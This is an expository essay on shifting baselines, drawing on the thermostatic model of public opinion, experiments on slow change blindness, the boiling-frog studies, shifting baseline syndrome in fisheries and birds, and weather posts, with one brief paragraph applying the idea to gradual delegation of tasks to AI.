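# Shifting baselines and the limits of public reaction to gradual change

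## How public opinion corrects policy, and why it needs a fixed standard

People judge change against a baseline, the past or present state that they treat as normal, and that baseline can move. An employee whose company began to monitor email ten years ago may no longer think of it as monitoring, and a colleague who joined last year never knew the office without it. Psychologists, ecologists, economists and political scientists have studied versions of this. It matters in politics because democracies rely on the public to object when a government goes too far, so that the government pulls back. If the baseline shifts along with a slow change, the public may never object, however far the change goes.

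The leading account in political science of how public opinion corrects policy is the thermostatic model. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Christopher Wlezien (1995) proposed that the public responds to policy much as a thermostat responds to temperature. People ask for more of a policy when government does less than they want, ask for less when it does more, and stop asking for change when the level suits them. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien compare policymakers to the furnace. Policy reaches the level voters want only if voters send a signal and politicians act on it, and the signal should fade as policy approaches that level.

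### The equation and what surveys record

The model fits in one line:

R = P* − P

P is the actual level of a policy, such as government spending on defence, and P* is the level people want. R, the relative preference, is P* minus P. The public wants more when R is positive, wants less when R is negative, and thinks the level is about right when R is near zero. Wlezien assumes only that some people want more than others, and he uses the median person to represent the public. He does not assume that ordinary people have a specific budget figure in mind, which he says would "border on the absurd".

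R, the public's relative preference for more or less policy, can change a great deal while nobody changes their mind. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an imaginary electorate whose voters hold fixed positions on a left-to-right scale from 0 to 100. Democratic governments set policy at 30 and Republican governments set it at 70. A third of the voters are to the left of 30, a third are between the parties and a third are to the right of 70. Under a Democratic government, only the left-hand third (33.3%) wants government to do more. Under a Republican government, policy is also to the right of the middle third, so they want more too, and the share rises to 66.7%.

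The example works because each voter's position is given, but pollsters do not have that information. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked since 1973 whether the country spends "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on areas such as defence, health and welfare. The answers measure R. Wlezien says that researchers do not observe P*, and thirty years later *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) reports that surveys still almost never ask people for their preferred level. Researchers have to infer it from conditions that probably shift it, such as consumer confidence, unemployment or national income.

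Since 1965, Gallup (2026) has asked Americans whether immigration should stay at its present level, increase or decrease. In 1965, 39% chose the present level, and in June 2026, 35% did. But far more people were immigrating by 2026, so these similar percentages reflect quite different wishes. Changes over short periods are easier to interpret, though still uncertain. The share wanting a decrease fell from 55% in June 2024 to 29% in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* links the swing among Republicans to fewer illegal crossings, a new president and new party messages. The first of these is the thermostatic response, in which fewer people ask for a decrease because P has fallen. But the share calling immigration a good thing rose from 64% to 79% between 2024 and 2025, before slipping to 73%, so some of the movement may have been in P*, the level people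 prefer.

### The test on American spending

Wlezien could not subtract P from P* directly, since he had no measure of P* and the other two quantities come in different units. He worked instead with changes from one year to the next:

ΔR = a + b₁ΔP* + b₂ΔP + e

Δ means "change in", a is a constant and e is whatever the other terms leave out. If the public behaves like a thermostat, b₁ should be positive, and b₂ should be negative because people who have just received more of something should ask for less of it than before. He measured R as net support, the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much". He measured P as the yearly percentage change in appropriations after inflation. Congress had already voted this money for the fiscal year when the interviews took place in the spring. He used stand-ins for P*. For defence, he took the share of Americans who disliked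 the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it, and for social programmes, he took people's expectations for the economy.

From 1977 to 1991, each 1% rise in defence appropriations was associated with a 2.70-point fall in net support for more defence spending. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.41, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fifteen yearly readings are few, but when Wlezien dropped 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, the coefficient was still −2.46.

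Social spending moved opinion much less. Net support for education, health, welfare, the environment and big cities did not respond reliably to each programme's own budget, but it fell by 0.18 points for each 1% increase in total spending on all five. Wlezien's explanation is that people hear little about particular social budgets and pick up only the general direction, for example that Reagan cut social programmes. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found the same general pattern for four of the five areas in data from 1976 to 2019. An extra $100 billion of total social spending (in 2012 dollars) lowered net support by about 2.4 points in the same year. These are correlations over time, and the size of the response varies a lot between policies, but the relationship has remained negative.

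### A standard that stays put and a standard that follows

Public opinion works like a thermostat, correcting policy only if people's standard stays roughly fixed. For example, suppose a city puts police cameras on 10 of its busiest streets, then on 20, 30 and 40. Residents initially want cameras on 20 streets. The table gives R for two cases. In one, the residents' standard stays at 20. In the other, once the number passes 20, they come to regard whatever number they have as right.

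| Streets with cameras (P) | R if P* stays at 20 | What residents say | P* if it follows P | R if P* follows P | What residents say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | more | 20 | +10 | more |
| 20 | 0 | about right | 20 | 0 | about right |
| 30 | −10 | less | 30 | 0 | about right |
| 40 | −20 | less, more insistently | 40 | 0 | about right |

If residents' standard stays fixed, demand for fewer cameras appears at 30 streets and doubles at 40. If their standard follows policy, that demand never appears, even though the city ends with twice as many camera streets as they first wanted. The standard could also stay ahead of policy. If the number of streets residents want (P*) were always ten above the actual number (P), the pollster would record a constant wish for more. Similarly, *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2019) reports that American preferences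 on welfare stayed fairly flat while spending rose.

A city council that read only the poll could not tell contented residents from those whose standard had slipped. The slippage may not always be a mistake. Some residents may have learned that the cameras prevent burglaries, and would defend having them on 40 streets even if reminded of the old number. Others may have forgotten what the streets were like before. Both groups say "about right", and the council could tell them apart only through a comparison with the earlier state.

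The regression has the same problem. Suppose that a share c of every change in policy passes into what people want. Then a one-unit rise in P raises P* by c, and R falls by 1 − c instead of by 1. If c is a half, the response is half as strong, and if c is 1, the public does not respond at all. If everything were measured on a common scale, a researcher could calculate c from the coefficient. But Wlezien's coefficients compare points of net support with percentages of a budget, so nobody knows what coefficient a fully fixed standard would have produced. The weak response on social spending might mean that people noticed little, as he argues, or that their standard partly adjusted to what they were getting. The defence result does rule out a standard that catches up completely within the year, since the coefficient would then be close to zero.

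Slower drift in P* is harder to exclude. Because the regression uses yearly changes, any steady movement in P* ends up in the constant a, and Wlezien's constants were clearly positive. The constant for defence was 11.53, so with attitudes to the Soviet Union unchanged, appropriations had to grow by about 4.3% a year (11.53 divided by 2.70) to keep net support steady. The equivalent for social spending was about 8%. P* was therefore rising faster than the economy was growing. Wlezien suspected that people want more public spending as they grow richer, but he did not test this.

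Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that preferred levels rise with national income. But real GDP and total social spending have a correlation of 0.95 in their data, so it would be hard to tell from such figures whether the standard rose because Americans became richer or because they got used to bigger programmes.

### Where correction can fail

If nobody in the city with cameras on 40 streets is asking for fewer, this could have happened in three ways.

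- The change went unseen. Residents still want 20 and believe that they have about 20.
- The preferred level moved with the change. Residents know that there are 40 and now think 40 is right.
- Residents feel the gap but do not voice it. They know that there are 40, want 20, and keep quiet because they expect nothing to come of complaining.

The council receives no signal in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. Publishing the number of cameras would help people who had not noticed. It would do little for people whose standard has shifted, because they would need a reminder of how things were before. It would do nothing for people who have given up.

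AI delegation means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people once handled. It is exposed to all three failures because organisations can do it one task at a time, often out of public view, and each step can make the next seem ordinary. Polls and elections could then show little objection to a level of delegation that people would have refused at the start. This could lead to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over how society runs.

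There is some dispute about how much people must know about policy to respond to it. *The Thermostatic Model*, a chapter of Soroka and Wlezien's 2009 book, makes it a condition that the public acquires information about policy, processes it and adjusts. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien argue that even people who mostly ignore politics can do this, because very basic knowledge of the direction of change is enough and the media supply it. Soroka and Wlezien's later book, *Information and Democracy*, likewise finds that news coverage is a critical link between spending and opinion. Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien, in *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness*, treat clear and accurate information as a precondition that limits on the press could remove.

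In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues think that most people use an even simpler shortcut. Americans know which party holds the White House, and they know that Democrats tend to expand government and Republicans to shrink it, so they infer the direction of policy without following it. Their example is the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The public saw it as decidedly liberal, though its central rule came from the conservative Heritage Foundation and the whole plan resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had backed in Massachusetts. Still, people seem to react to spending as well as to the president's party. When Van Hauwaert and colleagues added the president's party to their analysis, it had an effect of its own, but the response to spending shrank only from −24.33 to −21.05 points per trillion dollars.

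If voters react largely to party labels, the thermostatic response should be weakest on issues that do not divide the parties. Atkinson and colleagues give space exploration and drug treatment as examples of policies where opinion does not respond to a change of president. Wlezien, who studied budgets, also found little or no reliable response on space, foreign aid and crime. Voters would have no party label to react to when a change comes in small steps under governments of both parties, or when companies make it without any government decision.

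The public's preferred level of policy can move without impairing correction. On racial equality, women's rights and gay rights, American opinion has moved in one direction for decades, partly because people changed their minds and partly because younger generations replaced older ones. Atkinson and colleagues argue that these shifts in values drove policy, which in turn reinforced them. Correction fails when policy mainly shapes preferences, rather than the reverse, because people then judge a policy change by a standard that the change produced. Surveys of relative preference cannot show whether policy or preferences changed first. Correction can also fail through generational replacement, if the people who remember the earlier state have died.

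Even in a survey, people may not report a small gap between the spending they want and the spending they see. Depending on the year and the programme, between 25% and 50% of respondents told the General Social Survey that spending was "about right", and Wlezien notes that this group includes people on the verge of saying "too much".

Larger changes can pass without protest as well. Tesler (2025), in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood*, points out that support for government services rose slightly between 2020 and 2024, under a Democratic president and after a sharp rise in federal spending, when the thermostatic model predicts a fall. Opinion on immigration did swing against the government in those years. Tesler attributes the difference to Republicans attacking Joe Biden over immigration and similar issues while mostly leaving his popular spending laws alone. Alternatively,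 people's preferred level of services may have risen during the pandemic, and the survey answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Answering a survey takes almost no effort, but writing to a representative, changing one's vote or giving up a service takes more, and many people will not do these things if they expect to lose anyway. They have some reason to expect that. Wlezien observed that American opinion became steadily more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. He reasoned that opinion would have settled quickly if politicians had responded fully to what the public was asking for.

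## Why slow change is hard to see

Residents cannot object to new police cameras they never notice. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure to notice on a small scale, using pictures that change while people look at them. Viewers often miss a large change in plain view when it happens gradually, an effect called slow change blindness.

Research on slow change grew out of an older finding, that people miss large changes when a blink, a cut in a film or a blank screen lasting a tenth of a second interrupts their view. In one experiment, people often did not notice when researchers replaced the stranger they were talking to with someone else. The usual explanation was that a sudden change produces a flicker that draws attention to one spot, and that the interruption hides the flicker. If so, someone watching an uninterrupted picture should notice any change large enough to see.

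### Photographs that change over twelve seconds

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, tested how well people detect gradual changes in edited photographs of ordinary scenes. In one experiment an object such as a chimney appeared or disappeared, and in the other an object or area changed colour. Some viewers watched a 12-second film that dissolved the original photograph into the edited one in 144 small steps. Others saw the original for 11.25 seconds, a grey screen for a quarter of a second, and then the edited version. All the viewers knew that something would change and were trying to find it, and at the end they clicked where they thought it had happened.

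Simons and colleagues also showed nine people the two versions in immediate succession to check whether the changes were visible. They asked other groups to guess from single photographs what was likely to change, to estimate how often people could click on the right place by luck. The table shows the share of changes that people located.

| How the change happened | Objects added or removed | Colour changes |
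|---|---|---|
| Suddenly, with no interruption | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Behind a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Not shown (people guessed) | 16% | 20% |

People found nearly all the changes when they happened suddenly, so viewers of the gradual films missed changes they could have seen. For objects, the gap between 64% and 57% is small enough to be chance. Colour changes were harder to spot in the gradual film than with the blank screen, though with 12 viewers in each group the difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

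Simons and colleagues suspected that objects were easier to spot in the films because the intermediate stages looked wrong. A half-faded chimney is transparent, unlike any real chimney, but a door halfway between red and brown looks ordinary. Most policy changes are more like the colour changes, since a city with cameras on 25 streets looks no stranger than a city with cameras on 20.

Some correct clicks were lucky guesses, so the colour result overstates how much viewers saw. If people who missed a change guessed as well as the guessing group, viewers saw only about 14% of the gradual colour changes (31 minus 20, divided by 80) and about 26% of those behind the blank screen.

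The changed area ranged from under 1% to 12% of the picture, but viewers did no better when it was larger. People attending to the right spot could see the change happening, but nothing drew attention to that spot. Simons and colleagues also speculate that viewers of a gradual film may memorise less of the picture because they trust that any visible change will catch their eye. Viewers who know that a blank screen is coming expect to rely on memory, so they study the picture. One participant in a pilot study had her own idea for watching the gradual film. She studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the film was over, and then compared the end with what she remembered.

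### Faces and large objects

People can miss gradual changes even in something as familiar as a face. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues showed viewers photographs of three actors together and slowly morphed one actor's expression between neutral and emotional. Although viewers knew to look for a gradual change, only about 15% detected it on a given trial. They detected about three times as many changes when a blank screen came between the two versions of the photograph, and 81% to 85% of changes when the change was sudden. They noticed changes of expression more often than colour changes in the same scenes.

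The 15% is much lower than the 31% in the earlier colour experiment, but part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. David and colleagues counted a change as detected only if the viewer clicked on the right area, described what had changed and did not call the answer a guess.

People can miss a slow change even in the middle of a picture. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, made cartoon videos in which a large central object or surface, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds. The videos also contained up to three quick changes lasting a second each, so that the experimenters could ask what had changed without hinting at a slow change. Of the 923 people included in the analysis, who each watched one video, only 12% reported the slow colour change, whereas viewers reported 44% of the quick changes.

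Whether viewers noticed a slow colour change depended on how different the two colours were. Almost nobody noticed yellow turning to orange, while about a quarter noticed blue turning to yellow. Viewers could still tell yellow from orange. In three pictures where nobody had noticed the slow change between them, nearly 80% of people noticed the same change when it happened quickly.

Practice did not help either. In another experiment, 132 people watched five videos in a row and described any changes after each one. Four noticed a slow change, and none of the four noticed a second. The quick changes were probably not distracting people, because viewers did hardly any better without them. Of 58 people shown three slow changes and no quick ones, four noticed one. Frey and colleagues accept that people might have noticed more if they had tried harder.

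### What viewers remember of the earlier state

Viewers who miss a change as it happens could still discover it afterwards by comparing the picture with their memory of how it began. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, looked at why this seldom happens. They showed people similar videos and then covered the object that had changed colour. Some viewers saw a plain grey box as the cover, which leaves the brief memory of what the eyes have just seen mostly intact. Others saw a busy cartoon, which overwrites that memory and leaves only longer-lasting ones. The object then reappeared in one colour, and viewers said whether it matched what they had seen just before the cover.

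After the grey box, people accepted the final colour more often than the starting colour, so their brief memory had updated as the colour changed. After the cartoon, they accepted the starting, middle and final colours about equally often, but usually rejected a colour from the far side of the colour wheel. In another experiment, with 308 people, the object stayed the same colour throughout. After the cartoon, viewers accepted the real colour and a similar one they had never seen about equally often.

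Frey and colleagues conclude that viewers have two kinds of memory, neither of which reveals a slow change in colour. The precise memory contains only recent colours, because new images keep overwriting it. The lasting memory goes back further but is too coarse to distinguish yellow from orange. In the experiment where researchers asked viewers directly, 96.6% of 417 people missed the slow change, even though they had just answered a question about the object's colour.

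If this explanation is right, people should notice a slow change between colours that even the coarse memory can tell apart. If they still miss it, the likelier explanation is that they remember the earlier state but never compare it with the present one. In the earlier set of videos, roughly three-quarters of viewers missed a slow change between blue and yellow, which are about as far apart as the colours that people could usually distinguish from memory. Detection did rise with the distance between the colours, as the coarse-memory explanation predicts, so coarse memory and a failure to compare may both be at work. The memory results came from different people, though, and nobody tested the memories of these viewers.

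To notice a gradual change, people who remember the earlier state well enough may need only a prompt to compare it with the present, but those whose memory is too coarse need a record.

A 2004 experiment by Hollingworth and Henderson, which Frey and colleagues describe, resembles a shifting baseline even more closely. Viewers did not notice when the viewpoint of a scene slowly rotated, but they did notice when it returned to where it had started. Their sense of how the scene looked had shifted with the picture, so the original view seemed like a change. Other work suggests that people keep some memory of earlier states. After watching a face change slowly, they remembered a combination of its early and late expressions.

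### The boiling frog

Boiling water would kill a frog, although the best-known story about gradual change says the frog would jump out. The story also says that a frog in cool water that slowly heats up will stay until it is cooked. Nineteenth-century physiologists tested that claim and got conflicting results.

In 1869, Friedrich Goltz heated frogs with and without brains while looking for the seat of the soul. The frog without a brain stayed in the water, but the intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C. Heinzmann in 1872 and Carl Fratscher in 1875 heated the water far more slowly and reported that intact frogs did not try to leave. In 1888, William Thompson Sedgwick argued that the heating rates explained the disagreement. He thought a normal frog would not try to escape if the water warmed slowly enough, but somewhat faster heating would disturb it, even at a rate one could fairly call gradual.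 This would mean there is a critical heating rate below which the frog never reacts.

| Experiment | Heating | Rate (°C per minute) | What the frogs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz, 1869 | 17.5 to 56 °C in about 10 minutes | 3.8 | Tried to escape at 25 °C |
| Heinzmann, 1872 | 21 to 37.5 °C in 90 minutes | just under 0.2 | Did not try to escape |
| Fratscher, 1875, two frogs | 20 to 38 °C and 20.3 to 36.5 °C, each in under 2 hours 20 minutes | about 0.12 | Stayed until they stopped breathing |
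| Fratscher, 1875, another test | 21 to 25 °C in 31 minutes, then 26 to 29 °C in 5 minutes | 0.13, then 0.6 | Tried to escape after the heating sped up |
| Bullfrog study, 2020 | Dry container | 0.17 to 0.87 | All 15 normally hydrated frogs left |

Modern zoologists have mostly dismissed the boiling frog story. Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians respond to heat, said in 2002, "The legend is entirely incorrect!" He described tests in which the temperature rises by about 1 °C a minute and the frog becomes more and more active until it jumps out, if it can. That is about eight times as fast as Fratscher's heating, so these tests do not contradict Sedgwick.

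The slowest heating rate in the 2020 study by Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho was about the same as Heinzmann's, and the bullfrogs still left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C whatever the heating rate. That is evidence against Heinzmann's result, although he heated water and they heated a dry container. Their slowest rate was faster than Fratscher's, so they did not test the conditions in which his two frogs died.

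Fratscher's two frogs are weak evidence that slow warming goes unnoticed. They died at about the temperature at which the bullfrogs jumped out, and heat may have disabled them before they tried to move. In the 2020 study, eight of 15 severely dehydrated bullfrogs also stayed in the container and died, at heating rates that healthy frogs escaped. An animal that does not move may have noticed the heat but been unable to respond. The water in the slow tests never went above 38 °C, so no frog was boiled. The claim that a frog could "actually be boiled without a movement" comes from a psychologist's 1897 summary of the experiments.

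These results suggest that frogs normally escape from gradual heating, but they leave uncertain what frogs do when it is as slow as Fratscher's. They also suggest that an animal could decide when to leave either by the temperature or by how fast it is rising. The healthy bullfrogs left at about the same temperature however fast they were warming, like residents whose preferred number of cameras stays fixed. Fratscher's other frog became agitated between 26 and 29 °C, soon after the heating sped up, which looks more like a reaction to speed. In a later study, gardener ants left at lower temperatures when the heating was slower, the opposite of what the boiling-frog story predicts.

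### A subsidy that rises slowly

Changes can also be too gradual to affect what people do with their money. In *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, Offerman and van der Veen (2015) tested this with an experiment in which each participant decided how much money to keep and how much to put into a pool that benefited the whole group. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each person did better by holding back. Offerman and van der Veen subsidised the contributions, raising the subsidy very quickly for some participants and very slowly for others.

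An intermediate subsidy had a modest effect however it was introduced. A large subsidy had a strong effect if it rose quickly but only a modest effect if it rose gradually. This suggests that gradual change can weaken people's reactions to benefits as well as to threats. A government that wants people to respond to a subsidy might do better to introduce it all at once.

Participants may not have noticed the small increases, just as viewers did not notice the changing colours. But they may also have noticed and had no reason to act. In such experiments, how much people give often depends on how much they expect others to give. A sudden large subsidy gives everyone a reason to expect higher contributions from the others at the same moment, whereas a slow increase never creates such a moment. Public protest may work in a similar way, because people are more willing to complain when they think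 others will join them. If so, a government could avoid opposition by making changes in small steps, even if every citizen could see them. One laboratory experiment on contributions cannot show that this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that people who don't react haven't noticed.

### From seconds to years

The visual experiments lasted 12 to 20 seconds, while a policy may change over decades. The precise memory that the videos overwrote fades quickly even when nothing changes, so it could not help anyone judge a ten-year change in policing. Over years, people rely on what they remember of daily life and what others tell them, and they forget, which is a separate problem from failing to see. They also do not watch a policy continuously, so a resident who notices the cameras once every few months is more like the viewers who saw a blank screen between two photographs. Those viewers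 found more of the colour changes than people who watched the whole video, but they still missed most of them.

Unlike the viewers, a society can also look up how things were before. Cities keep budgets, photographs and counts of their cameras, so a resident can compare this year with ten years ago without relying on memory. The pilot participant who closed her eyes during the film made a similar comparison from memory. Records help only if someone consults them, and they may leave out what matters. For example, a city might publish its number of cameras every year but not how long it keeps the recordings.

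People in a society can also talk to each other. In an experiment each person watches alone, so if 3% of viewers notice a slow change, they can't alert the other 97%. In a city of a million people, 3% would be 30,000 residents, and a single journalist or campaigner among them could tell everyone else. People who are told where to look while a change is under way have a good chance of seeing it, as attentive viewers of the dissolving photographs did. Once the change is over, whoever raises the alarm has to show what was there before.

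Finally, the changes in the photographs did not affect the viewers. People may notice a policy through its consequences, such as a fine, a higher bill or a wrongful arrest, even if they never followed the steps that led to it. Harmful changes are therefore easier to notice than a car that turns from yellow to orange, but only once the harm reaches people who can connect it to the policy.

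## Shifting baselines in nature and weather

People who judge the state of a sea or a forest may have last seen its earlier state decades ago, or never, whereas people who watched a chimney fade from a photograph had seen it whole a few seconds earlier. In a one-page essay from 1995, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that scientists in his field tend to treat the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers as the natural state and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts work when there are fewer fish and treats that smaller number as natural. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

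Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year for 90 years, and three scientists study it one after another for 30 years each. Each sees the stock fall by about 45%. The total fall is 84%, but none of the three would report it if each measured the decline from their own first year.

Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, counted 1,560 citations of Pauly's essay, including some in work on oil spills and disaster planning. They also found an early forerunner of his idea. In 1903, H. C. Dannevig, who was in charge of fisheries investigations in Australia, reported what fishers said when asked whether there were as many Murray cod as before. Their answers changed evenly from the younger fishers to the older ones, which convinced him that the supply was drifting.

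### Never knowing and forgetting

A baseline can shift because young people never knew the earlier state and nobody told them about it, which researchers call generational amnesia. It can also shift through personal amnesia, in which people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. In the first case, older people still remember and could tell the young, but when the witnesses themselves have forgotten, only records can show what was there before.

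Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, set two conditions for showing that generational or personal amnesia has happened. Biological data must show that the environment changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with those data. If both conditions hold, a difference in perception between age groups, or between people with more and less experience, is evidence of generational amnesia. If people who lived through the change describe the past as being like the present, that is evidence of personal amnesia.

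The conditions are strict because older people can be wrong too. Psychologists use the term memory illusion for a false memory, such as remembering a decline that never happened. The table shows how survey answers would look in each case.

| | What the records show | People who were there say | People who came later say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Decline | There was a decline | Nothing has changed |
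| Personal amnesia | Decline | Nothing has changed | Nothing has changed |
| Memory illusion | No change | There was a decline | Nothing has changed |

Generational amnesia and memory illusion both lead old people to report more decline than young people, so a researcher who finds this pattern cannot tell without records which group is mistaken. Personal amnesia produces no age gap, so a survey designed only to detect one would miss it.

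### Fishers, garden birds and a restored river

Some of the best-known field evidence comes from the Gulf of California in Mexico. Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, report that fish resources in the upper Gulf fell by at least 60% in 50 years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) questioned 108 fishers there from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

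The counts of species and sites are weaker evidence than they seem. A young fisher who lists few depleted sites may be describing their own career accurately, because the other sites were already empty when they started. The stronger evidence is that few young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had been productive. People who remembered this were still alive, but most young fishers had not learned it from them.

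In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues used online questionnaires to ask the public to rank how common ten British bird species were, both at the time of the survey and when the participants were 18. They compared the answers with long-term monitoring data from the British Trust for Ornithology. Young people were less aware of the changes than older people, according to Royal Holloway's summary of the results, *Younger generation fail to notice environmental decline due to generational amnesia* (2020).

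Jones's (2021) doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, describes the bird study as the first evidence that the syndrome affects how much priority the public gives to conserving species in decline. People who do not know that a bird used to be common have less reason to ask for its protection. Knowledge of species mattered as well as age. In Jones's combined British and Finnish data, people who recognised more species tended to rank the birds more accurately, so knowledge may partly make up for not having seen earlier bird populations.

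A survey in China suggests that shifting baselines are not always generational. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied Qunli New Town, a district that the city of Harbin built in the 2000s on former farms, fishponds and marsh. The environment there got worse and then better. The river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The researchers compared official records with the answers of 1,018 people in the area to an online questionnaire.

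How long people had known the area predicted how much they knew about it, but their age did not. People gave about 2.4% fewer correct answers about Qunli's earlier state for each year later that they first got to know it. By that estimate, a person who arrived ten years after a neighbour would get about a fifth fewer right, whether they were 25 or 60. Similarly, an employee who joined a company after it began to monitor email would know less about how it was before, whatever their age. Organisations and cities replace their members much faster than societies replace generations, so knowledge of the earlier state can disappear from them sooner.

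The Harbin survey also shows that people can lose sight of a decline after conditions recover. Some respondents who had known the area before its recovery began in 2009 said that it had simply improved, which Gao and colleagues classify as personal amnesia. Media coverage also contributed. People who got their information from state-run television knew less about the area's earlier condition, and a 28-year-old bank clerk repeated a television account that the river had never been seriously polluted this century. Gao and colleagues describe their official data as limited, but the data were clear enough to contradict her.

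People whose work involves counting seem less vulnerable. For her thesis, Jones also interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. Their views of the past, present and ideal numbers of six species did not differ significantly with experience. The sample was small, but she calculated that any difference a larger one could detect would be too slight to matter in practice. Perhaps bird managers use the same records, whereas fishers rely on their own catches.

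### How often researchers meet the conditions

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 studies that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, saw the state of the environment. Older people had the higher standard in 55 of the studies' 77 measures and younger people in nine, while 13 were unclear. Soga and Gaston leave out the unclear measures and report that 86% of the rest point to a falling baseline. The figure is 71% if all 77 are counted.

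Most of these studies do not meet Papworth's conditions, because they lack precise information on the past environment. Soga and Gaston give four examples of studies that had this information, including the British bird study. They argue that false memories are unlikely to explain much, since almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a good reason to believe older people are right about the direction of change, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gap between old and young, since older people could remember a real decline and still exaggerate it.

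The count also leaves out how large each difference was and whether it was statistically significant. It includes studies that asked people how much the environment had changed. Soga and Gaston accept that this is a less direct way to measure a baseline, and it raises the same problem as the young fishers' lists. Researchers may also have left some negative results unpublished, especially in fisheries research, where the idea began. In studies of depleted natural resources, mostly fisheries, 22 of 23 measures showed the expected pattern, compared with 24 of 42 for climate change.

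All 73 studies compared age groups at a single moment rather than following the same people over time, so the young may have had lower standards than the old for reasons unrelated to decline, such as spending less time outdoors. Soga and Gaston point out that such a gap could persist without the population's average standard falling. Researchers would have to ask the same questions again years later to show that the standard has changed. Alleway and colleagues conclude that evidence is still lacking on why baselines shift across a whole society without anyone noticing.

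It is also hard to show that a shifted baseline changes what people want. Soga and Gaston's earlier review describes the pine forests of north-central Arizona, which grew much denser over a century because people kept fire out of them. Nearby residents were less likely to support thinning the forests. Ostergren and colleagues, who surveyed them in 2008, inferred that they were used to dense forest and found it hard to see a thinned one as healthy. In the thermostatic model, their preferred level (P*) would have followed the actual level (P). But nearby residents may also dislike the smoke and noise of the work, which would produce the same survey result.

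### Two billion posts about the weather

Some of these problems don't arise with weather, because thermometers have recorded it widely for decades and people often comment on it. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used such comments to estimate which past weather people treat as normal. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the mainland United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and selected those with weather-related words.

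Moore and colleagues first calculated each county's average temperature in each week of the year from 1981 to 1990, to use as a fixed standard. They then tested whether people posted more about the weather when a week was hotter or colder than that standard, after allowing for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and the usual differences between places and seasons. Unusual cold in cold weather drew more posts, and so did unusual heat when it was already hot and humid.

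Some counties had warmed or cooled much more than others since the 1980s, and by different amounts at different times of year. Moore and colleagues could therefore compare places where a given departure from 1980s temperatures was new with places where it had lasted for years. They estimated the effect of temperatures in each of the previous 15 years. Unusual temperatures two to eight years earlier reduced the number of posts about similar temperatures now, and those two to four years earlier had the largest effect. After about five cold years in a row, a week 3 °C colder than in the 1980s no longer drew extra posts. The extra posts about heat seemed to fade even faster, but those estimates are less precise because fewer places were hot and humid enough to include.

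Moore and colleagues turned this into a formula for the baseline B, the temperature that people expect:

B = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

T₂ is the temperature two years ago, T₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on. The weights w₂ to w₈ say how much each year counts, and they add up to 1. Now suppose that the climate warms steadily by g degrees a year and that no year is unusual. The temperature two years ago was 2g lower than today's, the temperature three years ago was 3g lower, and so on up to 8g. So the gap between today's temperature T and the baseline is:

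T − B = g × (2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈)

The sum in brackets is the average age of the weather people use for comparison, so it lies between two and eight years. If the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year, people always feel 0.1 to 0.4 °C of warming. After 50 years the climate is 2.5 °C warmer than at the start, but the warming people feel has not grown, and it would grow only if the climate warmed faster.

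Real weather also varies from year to year, which can hide such a small gap. Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate in this century under very high emissions. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average but were usually only slightly above the moving baseline. In 26% of years they were below it, so Americans could live through severe warming and still feel that about a quarter of years were cooler than expected.

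### Attention fades but discomfort does not

People may stop posting about unusual temperatures because they have adapted, for example by buying air conditioners or heavier coats. This would be good news, since the temperatures would bother them less. Or the temperatures may bother them as much as before but no longer surprise them.

To test whether people had adapted or had only stopped remarking on the weather, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention it, using two methods that score how positive or negative the language is. Posts were more negative when cold weather was unusually cold or hot, humid weather was unusually hot. This effect had not faded even after five to ten years of the same unusual temperatures, long after people had stopped remarking on them. They found no sign that people had adapted, though this does not prove that nobody had.

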